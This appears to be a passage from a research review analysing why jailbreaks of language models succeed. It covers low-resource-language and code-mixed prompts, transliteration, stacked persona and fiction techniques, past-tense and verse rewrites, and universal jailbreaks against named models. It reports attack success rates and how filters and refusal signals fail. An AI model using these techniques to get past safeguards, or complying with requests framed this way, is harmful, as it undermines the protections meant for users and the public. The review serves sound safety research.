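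Ivanova concludes that the directions computed from Bashkir and Tajik do not reliably control refusal in any language. The evidence is strong for Bashkir, because removing its direction left English compliance almost unchanged and lowered compliance in Bashkir. The evidence is weaker for Tajik, because removing its direction raised compliance in Belarusian from 24.7% to 71.9%. The Bashkir direction resembled the English one more closely in later layers than in the layer Ivanova tested, so the refusal signal may exist in Bashkir but form too late. This evidence comes from one model and machine translations that no native speaker checked.

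### How a readable signal can be too weak

In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) argue that models often detect that a request in a low-resource language is harmful but fail to refuse it. They extended Wang and colleagues' collection to 23 languages and tested the same three models. On average, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests in high-resource languages and 43.9% in low-resource ones. They refused only 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages.

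They then computed a harmfulness direction from the ten high-resource languages and used it to rank requests in the other languages. They scored the ranking by AUC, the measure Mishra and colleagues used, which is the probability that a random harmful request ranks above a random harmless one. A random ranking would score 0.5. The AUC was above 0.85 in most languages, including some in which the model seldom refused.

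This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the readings, while refusal may depend on their size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model refuses whenever the reading exceeds 5, and that readings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 around each average.

| | Average reading, harmful | Average reading, harmless | AUC | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
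| English | 7 | 3 | 0.998 | 98% |
| Language A | 4 | 0 | 0.998 | 16% |
| Language B | 4 | 2 | 0.92 | 16% |

In language A, harmful requests are as easy to tell from harmless ones as in English, but every reading is 3 lower. Adding 3 to each reading would restore the English behavior exactly. Language B has the same refusal rate as language A, but its harmful and harmless readings are also closer together. Adding 2 to each reading would make the model refuse 84% of harmful requests and 16% of harmless ones. Adding more would make it refuse more of both.

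Real models seem to have both problems. Aziz and colleagues found that harmful requests in low-resource languages had lower readings on average. Adding the harmfulness direction often restored refusal, though these languages needed more of it. They then built a classifier to control when to add or remove the direction, and adjusted the classifier using 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language. Refusal of harmful requests in the low-resource languages rose to 67.2%, while refusal of harmless ones rose only to 12.7%.

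In Gemma, the classifier had missed the harm in 93.7% of the harmful requests that still got through. In Qwen, it had detected the harm in 67.8% of such requests, and the model complied even after the researchers added the direction. A reading just below the threshold therefore cannot explain all of Qwen's failures.

### Are weak separation and failure to act rivals?

The two seemingly opposed explanations rest on much the same measurement. Both teams computed a difference of means from versions of the same data. Wang and colleagues call the result a refusal direction, and Aziz and colleagues call it a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues separated refusal from harmfulness in English, but neither of these studies does so.

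The same activations can also have a low silhouette score and a high AUC because the silhouette score uses distance in every dimension, while the AUC uses only the reading along one direction. Suppose harmful and harmless activations differ by an average of 4 along one of 100 dimensions, and each group varies randomly with a standard deviation of 1 along every dimension. The typical distance between two requests is about 14.1 within a group and 14.7 across groups, so the silhouette score is only about 0.04. The AUC along the useful dimension is 0.998.

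For most languages, then, weak separation and failure to act seem to describe the same thing, a harm signal that is present but smaller than in English. The two explanations conflict in the rarest languages, where the signal may be missing. Aziz and colleagues found the signal even in those languages, but their test was fairly easy because the harmful and harmless requests came from different collections and could be told apart partly by subject or style.

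*Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used a harder test, pairing each of 385 harmful requests with a harmless one of nearly the same wording and translating both into 17 other languages. Probes trained on the activations of three models of about 8 billion parameters distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones with an AUC of at least 0.85 in most languages. In Yoruba and Zulu, the AUC fell close to chance in the later layers. Those models may represent the topic of a Yoruba request without representing its harmful purpose. Google Translate may also have obscured the few words that distinguished the two requests in each pair.

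Ifebi and colleagues describe the usual failure outside the very rarest languages as "subthreshold activation", which matches the invented example. They also report that the harm directions for low-resource languages are almost perpendicular to the English ones. This is weaker evidence that the directions differ than it seems, because noisy estimates of the same direction can also be almost perpendicular in a space with thousands of dimensions. Their evidence is correlational, since they did not alter the activations to see whether refusal changed.

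The coverage account easily explains a smaller signal. Safety training mostly in English would teach refusal in other languages only as far as pretraining had given them representations similar to those for English. But interference could produce the shift in language A. If the feature for a language pointed slightly against the harmfulness direction, it would lower the readings for all requests in that language by a similar amount, whereas misunderstanding requests should mainly lower the readings for harmful ones. Researchers could test this by comparing the drops for harmful and harmless requests and measuring the overlap between the language feature and the harmfulness direction, though overlap alone would not show that rarity had caused it.

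### Changing the script or the phrasing

Ifebi and colleagues also compared all four forms of language attack. Plain translation succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B about 8% of the time in high-resource languages, 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. A reply counted as a success if an automated judge did not label it a refusal. The researchers excluded replies in the wrong language or with garbled characters, but a fluent answer to a misunderstood question could still count.

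Transliteration had the largest effect on some widely used languages. Requests in romanized Korean or Hindi got past Llama's refusals 99% of the time, and requests in romanized Chinese did so 97% of the time. Requests in French written with Cyrillic letters succeeded 0% of the time. The combination account predicts the opposite, because romanized Hindi is common online and French in Cyrillic is uncommon.

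Yoruba, however, already uses the Latin alphabet, so romanizing it should change little. Yet on Qwen, plain translation into Yoruba succeeded 75% of the time and the "transliterated" version 0%. Something else about the prompts or the scoring may have changed, which makes the zero for French less trustworthy too.

To produce translation-like phrasing, the researchers translated each request into the target language, back into English, and then into the target language again. In Hindi, this raised the success rate on Llama from 15% to 48%. They suggest that the new phrasing makes the model worse at detecting harm. Repeated translation may also have made some requests vaguer or milder, in which case answering them was not always a failure.

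### Does mixing languages do more than its parts?

On five of six models, Yoo and colleagues found that prompts mixing languages succeeded more often than prompts in any single language they compared. With GPT-4o, the success rate was 13.7% in English, 21.0% in Javanese and 26.0% with the mixture. The exception was Claude 3 Sonnet, where the rate was 3.2% with the mixture and 13.4% in Korean. Success rates also rose when they mixed in more languages or used rarer ones.

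This does not show that mixing languages is itself what gets requests past refusal. The comparison covers only four of the ten component languages and leaves out Bengali. In Deng and colleagues' test, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers 28.3% of the time in Bengali, far more often than in Javanese. The models also often understood the mixture better than Javanese. Llama 3 8B gave a relevant reply to 78% of the mixtures and 55% of the Javanese requests. Dividing each success rate by the share of relevant replies gives a rough estimate of how often a model complies once it understands the request. By that estimate, the mixture was less effective than Javanese on three of the six models.

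Minionese allows a more direct comparison, because its code-switched prompts translate only the words that make a request harmful and leave the rest in English. On Llama, mixing in Zulu succeeded 85% of the time and mixing in Yoruba 82%, both below the rates for translating the whole request. The pattern may differ on Aya Expanse, a multilingual model, where mixing in either language succeeded 62% of the time and whole translations into low-resource languages averaged about 35%. Ifebi and colleagues suggest that mixing disrupts how a model identifies languages, but their internal measurements cover only plain translation.

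In the best-controlled test, Zhou and colleagues split 190 harmful requests into an instruction, such as "write a script", and the harmful content. They independently put each part in English, Chinese or Spanish and kept the connecting words in English. Translating the harmful content lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's refusal rate by 8.3 percentage points for Chinese and 6.7 for Spanish, while translating the instruction had no detectable effect.

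If the combination of languages itself lowered refusal, translating both parts should lower it by more than the sum of the effects of translating each part alone. The researchers detected no such extra effect on Gemini for any pair of languages, including Chinese with Spanish. They found one significant interaction on DeepSeek, where putting both parts in Spanish lowered refusal by less than that sum.

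Results from other settings are consistent with this. In *SpeechJBB* (2026), which tests models that take spoken requests, mixing English with another language raised jailbreak success only from 16.39% to 17.01%. Mixing two non-English languages had a larger effect, but English was usually the safest language on its own, so the absence of English could explain much of the difference.

Ordinary language mixtures can also hide harm. *Indi-RomCoM* (2026) reports that most models scored below 50% at detecting harm in instructions that mix English with romanized Indian languages. *Going PLACES* (2026) collected prompts that people had written in mixed languages to test image generators. A safety filter called ShieldGemma flagged fewer than 10% of these prompts, both in the mixed original and in English translation. It flagged 2.13% of all the prompts in English but not in the mixed version, which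 is more than a fifth of those it flagged in English.

Which part of the request is translated therefore seems to matter more than how rarely the languages appear together. This would make sense if the model relies on familiar English words to recognize harm. The amount of translated text could also matter, because the harmful part of Zhou and colleagues' requests was usually longer than the instruction. They tested only languages with plenty of training data, so mixing several rare languages might still have an extra effect.

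## Do combined techniques succeed where each alone fails?

Giarrusso and colleagues labeled the techniques in recorded jailbreak attempts and found that most attempts combined more than one. Role-play was the most common technique in these combinations. But combinations did not clearly work better than single techniques. The two single techniques with the most successes worked in 29% and 33% of the conversations that used them alone, while prefix injection, which stood out as a part of combinations, had a success rate of 31%. People may use combinations mainly for requests that are harder to get answered, which would make combinations look less effective than they are.

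If the combination account is right, a mixture should succeed more often than the separate effects of its ingredients predict, and the excess should grow as the ingredients appear together more rarely. Zhou and colleagues tested the first prediction for mixed languages and found almost no excess. Several studies of other attack techniques allow at least part of the same test, but none counted how often the techniques appear together in training data.

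### What the separate effects predict

Testing this requires success rates for the plain request, technique A alone, technique B alone, and both together. For example, if the plain request succeeded 2% of the time and each technique alone raised this to 10%, adding both gains of 8 percentage points to the 2% baseline would predict 18% for the pair.

Percentage points are a poor scale for this, because a model that refuses very firmly may show little change until its refusal is close to failing. A common alternative is to add the effects in log-odds, which means multiplying the odds. The odds of success are p / (1 − p), so they are 0.0204 at 2% and 0.111 at 10%. Each technique therefore multiplies the odds by about 5.44, and the two together give

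0.0204 × 5.44 × 5.44 ≈ 0.605, which is a success rate of 0.605 / 1.605 ≈ 38%.

So a jump from 10% to 38% is what one should expect if neither technique changes how well the other works. Other reasonable rules give other predictions from the same starting rates:

| Rule | Two techniques | Three techniques |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker tries each technique separately, and each succeeds or fails independently | 19% | 27% |
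| Refusal readings follow a bell curve, and each technique lowers them by a fixed amount | 31% | 60% |
| Each technique multiplies the odds by a fixed factor | 38% | 77% |

If the pair succeeded 35% of the time, it would exceed the second rule's prediction but fall short of the third's. An excess is convincing only if it is large enough to show up whichever rule is used.

### Role-play parts that belong together

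Chowdhury and colleagues came closest to the full design, since they tested every combination of a persona, a scenario and a set of instructions. Their average success rates for the plain request and for each part alone give these predictions in log-odds:

| Parts added to the request | Predicted | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Persona and scenario | 24% | 50.5% |
| Persona and instructions | 32% | 50.9% |
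| Scenario and instructions | 35% | 65.8% |
| All three | 41% | 80.2% |

The bell-curve rule gives nearly the same predictions, so this excess does not depend on the scale. The predictions are rough because they use averages across models and sets of requests whose plain success rates ranged from 0.5% to 35.4%. The uncertain labels also remain a problem. Still, these parts seem to reinforce one another.

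The excess disappears once the persona is in place. Adding either the scenario or the instructions to the persona alone raises success to about 51%. Together, those two effects predict 83% for the full prompt, slightly more than the observed 80.2%. If the model failed because scenarios and instructions of this kind rarely appear together, adding a persona should not remove the excess, since the prompt still combines them. More likely, the parts work together because any two make a fairly coherent role-play, while one alone is unconvincing.

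### A jump from 14% to 71%

Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, report a larger increase in jailbreak success on gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They combined a supposed lesson that contrasts good and bad answers, an expert persona, and a demand that the model assess its own answer. The success rate rose from 14.3% with one technique to 71.4% with all three.

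| Ingredients | Categories of harm in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| Contrast | 1 of 7 |
| Contrast and persona | 2 of 7 |
| Persona and self-assessment | 3 of 7 |
| Contrast and self-assessment | 5 of 7 |
| All three | 5 of 7 |

The researchers wrote 70 prompts, ten for each of seven categories, but every success rate in this comparison is a multiple of one-seventh. They seem to have counted categories instead of prompts, which would make the main result an increase from one successful category to five. They do not explain how many of the ten prompts had to succeed for a category to count.

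The researchers describe the model as resisting each technique individually, but they report results only for the contrast by itself. Without results for the persona alone, the self-assessment alone and the plain request, we can't directly calculate whether the combination did better than the separate effects would predict. Simple addition could have produced the numbers, though. If the effects add in log-odds, the first four rows imply success rates of about 2% for the plain request, 5% for the persona alone and 24% for the self-assessment alone. The same calculation predicts success in six categories for the full set, one more than the researchers observed. A difference of one category means very little, but there is no sign that the combination exceeded the sum of its effects. Adding the persona to the best pair also didn't improve the result, so success did not depend on combining all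 three techniques.

Shida and colleagues attribute the result to overload, much as Huang and colleagues did for invented codes. In their explanation, the self-assessment is the demanding extra task. This explanation competes with the combination account because such a task should weaken refusal regardless of how often it appears with the other ingredients in training data. They did not test it by replacing the self-assessment with a different task of equal difficulty. They also argue that safety training had taught the model to handle each technique but not their combinations, which is the coverage account.

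### Most pairs do not reinforce each other

A study that combines three chosen techniques and reports a much higher success rate may have chosen an unusually effective combination. *Compositional Jailbreaking* (Bugnot, Choi and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by testing all 132 ordered pairs of twelve techniques on three older models (GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and a DeepSeek chat model). A language model rewrote each of 520 harmful requests using one technique, then rewrote the result using another. The researchers scored only the prompts in which both techniques were still recognizable, and dropped roughly half of the pairs because those pairs seldom produced such prompts.

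Only 5% to 14% of the pairs, depending on the model, succeeded more often than either technique did alone, and no pair did so on all three models. Beating both techniques is a much easier standard than additivity, since two techniques that each succeed 10% of the time would pass it with a combined rate of 11%. Pairs that exceed additivity are therefore probably rarer still. The comparison also has a bias, which could favor either the pairs or the single techniques, because the rate for a pair comes from the prompts that kept both techniques, while the rate for a single technique comes from all 520 requests.

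Much of the apparent benefit of combining techniques came from one strong technique, setting the request in fiction. Fiction alone succeeded 46.6% to 69.9% of the time, while the average for all twelve techniques was between 7.0% and 14.8%. Combining fiction with a weak technique usually worked better than the weak technique alone but worse than fiction alone.

Some of the strangest combinations hardly worked. Pairing a command to ignore earlier instructions with scrambling, translation, encryption or paraphrase had an average success rate of 0.76%. This suggests that strangeness alone is not enough to get past refusal, but there are other possible explanations. The model may have been unable to interpret some of the prompts, and it may have recognized the command as an attack.

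The differences between models are also weak evidence against an explanation based on pretraining. Developers train on much of the same web text, so if pairs succeeded because the two techniques rarely appear together in that text, we would expect at least a few pairs to succeed on several models. But differences in safety training could hide such a pattern.

### Combinations on the flagship models of mid-2026

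FAR.AI, a research organization that tests the safeguards of AI systems, ran a much larger test on recent models in July 2026. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, collected 67 techniques, most of them adapted from public sources, and sorted them by the part they play in a prompt:

- 23 core strategies can carry the harmful request alone, for example by embedding it in a fictitious document.
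- 21 augmentations strengthen an attack without carrying the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority.
- 17 transformations change the form of the text, for example by encoding it or turning it into an image.
- 6 follow-ups are fixed messages that the attacker sends after the model's first reply.

Each attack used one core strategy, any number of augmentations, at most one transformation and an optional follow-up. The team limited transformations because stacking them tended to produce prompts that models could not read. This still left more than 100 million possible combinations. The team drew 1,000 at random, and one experienced red-teamer (a person who attacks systems to find their weaknesses) designed another 500. Both sets covered the 23 core strategies about evenly. The team left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies.

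The team used 72 harmful requests in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, they first tried each combination on 8 requests from a domain. If it succeeded on at least half, they tried it on 24 more, and they ran only the combinations that also passed this second stage on all 72. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it succeeded on at least 75% of the requests in at least one domain.

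| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Among 500 expert combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 |

The automated judges probably undercounted the successes against Grok and Gemini. In a sample that people had labeled, they missed 23.6% of the successes and counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. Plain requests almost never worked. The team sent each of the 360 plain requests ten times, and Grok 4.5 answered 15 of them at least once, while Gemini 3.1 Pro answered one.

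Plain requests almost never succeeded, while dozens of jailbreaks were universal, but the 75% rule can make a gradual effect look sudden. In the invented example with log-odds, one technique succeeds 10% of the time and two together succeed 38% of the time, so neither would count as a universal jailbreak. Three together succeed 77% of the time and would count, even though the techniques don't strengthen one another.

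### What the expert did differently

The expert's combinations became universal jailbreaks 77% of the time on Grok 4.5, compared with 6.3% for random ones. On Gemini 3.1 Pro the rates were 46% and 1.8%. The results suggest that the expert did better by choosing more effective techniques rather than by finding especially odd mixtures. For each technique, the team compared the success rates of random combinations with and without it. The five techniques that the expert used far more often than random search all raised the success rate. Five techniques that the expert left out had almost no effect or lowered it.

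The expert therefore did better largely by filling each prompt with techniques already known to work. The expert's attacks also did best against the same models and domains as the random ones, with a rank correlation of 0.93 across the ten pairings of the two vulnerable models with the five domains. Timm and colleagues conclude that the expert exploited the same weaknesses more effectively and did not find new kinds.

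Most universal jailbreaks from random search worked in a single domain, while many of the expert's jailbreaks worked in three or more. A prompt that works for chemical, explosive and cyber requests probably does not depend on a rare pairing of its framing with one topic, but it could still depend on a rare combination of its own techniques.

The average effect of each technique cannot show whether two techniques achieve more together than their separate effects would predict, but the random combinations could. Timm and colleagues chose each augmentation independently, so for any two augmentations the results should include prompts with both, only the first, only the second, and neither. If each augmentation appeared in about half of the 1,000 prompts, each of these four groups would contain about 250. Timm and colleagues do not report this comparison, which could be made for all 210 pairs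 of augmentations. Testing whether rarity matters would also require estimating how often each pair occurs in ordinary text and checking whether the rarest pairs most exceeded the predicted effect.

### Why the zeros are hard to interpret

A company can block a request before it reaches the model, so the results for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol don't necessarily show that their internal representations cope with unusual combinations. When the team sent the plain harmful requests, Anthropic's system blocked every one meant for Claude Fable 5. OpenAI's system blocked 81% to 100% of the biological and cyber requests meant for GPT-5.6 Sol, but no more than 20% in any other domain.

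These figures cover only plain requests, and the team does not give the corresponding rates for jailbreaks. The zeros therefore measure the whole product, including its filters, and cannot be attributed to the model's own representations. Something other than early blocking must have stopped most of the plain chemical and explosives requests to GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly the model's own refusal. But prompts full of attack techniques may trigger the filters more often than plain requests do.

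The biology results suggest that blocking requests makes universal jailbreaks harder to find. The systems around Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked 81% to 100% of plain biological requests, and random search found no universal jailbreak for biology on either model, but found some in every other domain. Blocking doesn't fully explain the results, because Grok's system also blocked 39% of plain chemical requests, yet chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to find a universal jailbreak for that model.

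The team also asked the models to classify the plain requests. If blocked attempts are counted as "harmful", Gemini 3.1 Pro labeled all 360 requests harmful, and Grok 4.5 labeled all but one harmful. The techniques must therefore have either hidden harm that these systems could otherwise detect or kept the models from acting on it. Success rates alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

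### Mixing harmful requests with harmless tasks

An attacker can also mix a harmful request with tasks that are not attack techniques. In *Intent-Hiding Jailbreaks*, Tian and Tandon (2026) used a language model to combine each of 100 harmful requests with one to five ordinary language tasks, such as translating a sentence, in a single query. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 3% of the requests on their own and 86% with one task added. When they also tried larger mixtures, the share reached 96%. For a version of the same size with different post-training, the corresponding shares were 0%, 35% and 73%.

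The comparison is uneven, which weakens its apparent support for the combination account, even though an everyday task could hardly get past refusal alone. The researchers tried each plain request once and each size of mixture 20 times, and they counted a request as answered if any attempt worked. If the attempts succeeded or failed independently, an average success rate of about 9% per attempt would be enough to reach 86%. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) describes the general problem that different variants of an attack succeed on different requests, so together they can succeed on more requests than even the best variant does.

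A second measurement suggests that a typical mixture helped the attacker no more than asking plainly, and that much of the benefit came from having 20 attempts. A judge model scored how fully each reply carried out the harmful request, from 0 for not at all to 1 for completely. In all six models with these scores, the average was lower when the query included one harmless task than when the request was made plainly. For Qwen3-4B, the average was 0.092 with the harmless task and 0.105 without it.

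The rewriting may also have mattered. To join the tasks naturally, the language model reworded the harmful request, and in some published examples it added an academic purpose or made the request milder. A fair control would rewrite each request 20 times without adding a harmless task. If those rewrites worked equally well, combining the tasks would have contributed nothing.

To explain why mixing should help, Tian and Tandon treat the apparent harmfulness of a query as the average of its tasks' harm probabilities. A harmful request with a probability near 1 and a harmless task with a probability near 0 average about 0.5, and three harmless tasks bring the average down to about 0.25. They count the harmful intent as hidden when the average matches that of a reference mix in which 10% of tasks are harmful, which is about 0.10 in their data. Reaching that level would take a median of 8.7 harmless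 tasks, allowing fractions of a task. Yet most of the gain on Qwen3-4B came with the first harmless task, when the average was still about 0.5, so hiding the intent in this sense was not necessary. Averaging also favors the attacker, because a filter that judged each task separately would flag the query for its most harmful task, however many harmless ones surrounded it.

The models also tended to carry out the harmful request less fully when it was mixed with more harmless tasks. In four of the six models, the average score fell steadily as the number of harmless tasks grew from one to five. For Mistral 7B it fell from 0.106 to 0.061. The other two models showed no consistent trend. The averages include refusals and replies that did only the harmless tasks, so they could fall even if the successful answers got no worse. The researchers also limited every reply to 512 tokens, which left less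 room for the harmful request as the list of tasks grew. Interference could also cause the decline, since more tasks activate more features at once, but the other explanations are simpler.

The decline may matter less for stronger models. Some of the attacks in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* combine several techniques, and the most capable model in that study kept most of its accuracy on average across all the attacks.

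## Are successful jailbreaks unusual inputs?

Researchers usually measure how unusual a prompt is by estimating either how improbable its words are or how far the activations it produces lie from those of ordinary prompts. The combination account concerns a third property, how rarely the prompt's concepts appear together in training data. These measures can disagree. A cake recipe full of typing errors has improbable words, but its concepts often appear together. "The pastry chef bought a submarine" combines concepts that seldom do, even though its words and their order are ordinary. Unusual activations might reflect either kind of oddity, or just the prompt's length.

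### How improbable are the words?

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The simplest language models are n-gram models, which predict each word from the n − 1 words before it by counting sequences in a collection of text. A bigram model (n = 2) uses

P(word | previous word) = count of the pair / count of the previous word

The perplexity of a text is the geometric mean of 1/P over its words. Suppose "of" follows "cup" half the time and "tea" follows "of" one time in 200. The probabilities of the last two words of "cup of tea" then multiply to 1/400, so the perplexity is √400 = 20. If "gravel" follows "of" one time in 20,000, "cup of gravel" has a perplexity of 200. The sentence about the submarine would have an unremarkable perplexity, because each pair of neighboring words is ordinary.

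In *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a bigram model from a trillion tokens of web pages, books, code and forum posts. They used it to block any prompt containing a run of eight tokens with a perplexity above 38,276, a limit that 99.9% of ordinary text passes. They tried five automated attacks on ten open models with 300 harmful requests. The filter stopped nearly all prompts from the two attacks that search for strings of tokens without regard to fluency, so the researchers adapted all five attacks to look only for prompts that would pass. The table gives average success rates.

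| Attack | Original, no filter | Adapted to pass the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Random search for a token string, plus a fixed template | 89% | 82% |
| Gradient-guided search for a token string | 28% | 24% |
| Evolutionary search for a fluent opening | 22% | 19% |
| Search for a fluent ending | 10% | 10% |
| Rewriting by a second language model | 13% | 13% |

The first two attacks were nearly as successful when they had to use more probable text, and they still did better than the attacks designed to be fluent. The strongest attack also puts the request inside a fixed template, which may explain part of its success.

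However, a prompt can pass this filter without being natural. The bigram model's tokenizer has 32,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token equal probability would have a perplexity of 32,000 on any text, which is below the limit. Under a stricter limit that 95% of ordinary text passed, the strongest attack succeeded at most about 25% of the time on Llama 2 7B, compared with about 62% under the lenient limit. Improbable wording therefore helped attacks on that model.

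The original attacks on Llama 2 7B relied heavily on token pairs that never occur in the trillion-token corpus, while the adapted versions rarely used them. On the newer Llama 3.1 8B, even the original attack used mostly common pairs, and it succeeded 97% of the time. Boreiko and colleagues suspect that the model's developer had trained it to resist gibberish. If so, how unusual a successful attack looks depends partly on which weaknesses the developer has already fixed.

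A rare pair of tokens is also not the same as a rare pair of concepts. Two word fragments in a machine-generated string may never have appeared side by side before, but they need not represent any concept. The score depends on how the tokenizer splits text in each language. When the researchers translated the harmful requests, the filter rejected 68.7% of the Finnish versions and none of the Chinese ones, even though the text collection is officially English-only.

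### Jailbreaks in ordinary sentences

Some jailbreaks use sentences that anyone might write. *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2024) used a language model to turn 100 harmful requests into questions about the past, the way "How do I bake bread?" might become "How did people bake bread?" GPT-4o complied with 1% of the original requests. With up to 20 rewrites of each, it complied with 88% according to one judge model and 65% according to a stricter one. According to the first judge, a single rewrite was enough for 57%. With up to 20 rewrites, the rate rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B.

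Those models are long out of date, but the comparison with near-gibberish suffixes is still informative. An automated search had found the suffixes on another model. By the stricter judge's count, the suffixes and the past tense each succeeded 47% of the time on GPT-3.5 Turbo. On GPT-4o, the ordinary past-tense questions still succeeded 65% of the time, while the far stranger suffixes succeeded 1% of the time.

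Questions about the future succeeded less often, at 61% on GPT-4o and 5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to the first judge. They are hardly more ordinary than questions about the past, so strangeness doesn't explain the difference. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that safety data may contain more harmful requests about the future than about the past, or that models treat historical questions as more innocent. The second explanation fits their observations of OpenAI's o1 models, whose reasoning summaries mentioned that a request might be harmful before the model answered it as a historical question. Many of those answers were too general to help an attacker much, so the success rates probably overstate the danger.

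These results fit well with the idea that safety training covers past-tense requests poorly. Making refusals of such requests 5% of the examples in GPT-3.5 Turbo's training cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 0%. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests on similar topics from 3% to 22%.

Questions about the past seem to work better as jailbreaks when they are phrased naturally. *PAST2HARM* (2026), which applies the attack to models that also handle images, reports that replacing verbs by rule worked much less well than having a language model rewrite the request. Rewrites that did not fit naturally into a discussion of history also did worse. If requests got past refusal because they were strange, we would expect the clumsy versions to work better, though they may also have kept more of the alarming wording.

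Hypothetical questions are another fairly ordinary form of jailbreak. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) tested them on seven small open models, where they succeeded 53.4% of the time, compared with 62.3% for disguised text and 7.7% for direct requests. These rates count partly harmful replies. The judge rated only 2.6% of all replies fully harmful, so the results are stronger evidence of weakened refusal than of useful help for an attacker.

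### Is a harmful request in verse a rare combination?

A harmful request written as a poem is a better candidate for an unusual combination. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2025) wrote 20 such poems and sent them to 25 models, which gave unsafe answers 62% of the time on average. They also had a language model convert 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. The rate of unsafe answers rose from 8.1% for the original prose prompts to 43.1% for the verse versions.

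The effect varied widely between developers. On the converted prompts, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.9% to 72.0% for DeepSeek's models, from 1.8% to 8.7% for OpenAI's, and from 2.1% to 5.2% for Anthropic's. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse prompts than to prose ones. Within the GPT-5 family, the smaller models were safer. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to work out what a figurative request means, or may refuse confusing inputs.

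Whether a harmful request in verse is a rare combination depends on what one counts. Many poems are about murder, poison and war, but very few ask for instructions of any kind. If verse is equally rare among requests on every topic, it is as unusual in a harmful request as in a request for a cake recipe. The ratio of observed to expected co-occurrence is then 1, as with the obscure encoding described earlier, and the attack uses a rare style rather than an atypical combination.

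The ratio could still differ between topics, since poets write about love and death more often than about data protection. If rare pairings cause the failure, verse should help an attacker most on the topics poets rarely write about. Bisconti and colleagues' results by topic allow a rough check.

| Topic of the converted prompts | Unsafe answers in prose | Unsafe answers in verse |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | 8.1% | 52.8% |
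| Indiscriminate weapons | 6.8% | 45.1% |
| Violent crime | 9.0% | 46.6% |
| Intellectual property | 7.9% | 44.2% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 8.3% | 36.8% |
| Sexual content | 11.9% | 36.5% |

The top row and the bottom two fit the prediction, but violent crime does not, because violence is one of poetry's oldest subjects and the rate rose slightly more for it than for intellectual property. Developers may also guard some topics more heavily than others. Without a count of how often poems deal with each topic, the table is at best weak evidence for the combination account.

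A more direct experiment suggests that word choice affects whether a jailbreak succeeds. In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) added and removed poetic devices in 30 pairs of prose and verse prompts for Qwen3-14B. Adding rhyme to prose turned 7 of 30 refusals into unsafe answers, but in all seven cases the researchers had replaced alarming words to make the rhymes work, and they attribute the change to that replacement. Moving the explicit harmful terms from the prose versions into the poems also changed how safely the model answered, while substituting fairly neutral words did not.

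Sorokoletova and colleagues conclude that successful literary jailbreaks both use an irregular style and avoid harmful vocabulary. Avoiding that vocabulary removes a useful but fragile cue that a request is harmful. It is hard to say how much the style adds by itself, because the sample was small, changing one poetic device often changed others, and the poems in the full collection were 3.3 times as long as the prose.

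Other literary styles have since worked. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) rewrote harmful prompts in five styles, including bureaucratic language, theological debate and stream-of-consciousness memoir. Across 31 models, the success rate rose from 3.8% for the original prompts to about 55% for the rewrites. Anthropic's models again had the lowest rate, 16.7%, but this was well above their rate for poetry.

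Besides changing the style, each of these prompts sets an interpretation task whose answer would contain the harmful procedure. Galisai and colleagues therefore say that the prompts exploit competing objectives as well as mismatched generalization. *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) attributes the success of poetry prompts mainly to mismatched generalization and that of folktale prompts mainly to competing objectives, but says that both probably contribute in each case.

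### Do jailbreaks look unusual inside the model?

Researchers often measure how far a prompt's activations are from ordinary ones using the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much ordinary activations vary in each direction. For example, if ordinary activations typically vary by 1 along one direction and by 10 along another, independent direction, a shift of 10 counts as a distance of 10 along the first and 1 along the second.

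*Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports a median distance of 7.1 for jailbreaks with machine-optimized suffixes, against 2.7 for both harmless prompts and plain harmful ones. The larger distance therefore comes from the suffix rather than the harmful content. To show that distance is related to success, we would also need the distances for suffixes that failed.

The evidence conflicts for jailbreaks in readable language. Kadali and Papalexakis (2026), in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace*, trained classifiers on compressed activations from each layer of eight models. The jailbreaks were mostly role-play and commands to ignore safety rules. The classifiers reliably separated them from harmless prompts, even in early layers, and even in models without safety training. Those models have no trained refusal for a jailbreak to defeat, so the classifiers must have detected something about the prompts themselves,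 such as their format.

*Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes a more informative comparison by separating harmful prompts that a model refused from those it answered. It studies models that accept images. Adding even a blank image to a harmful text prompt can make these models more likely to comply. In the middle and later layers, successful jailbreaks formed a cluster separate from both refused requests and harmless ones. The researchers conclude that the models recognized the harm but did not refuse.

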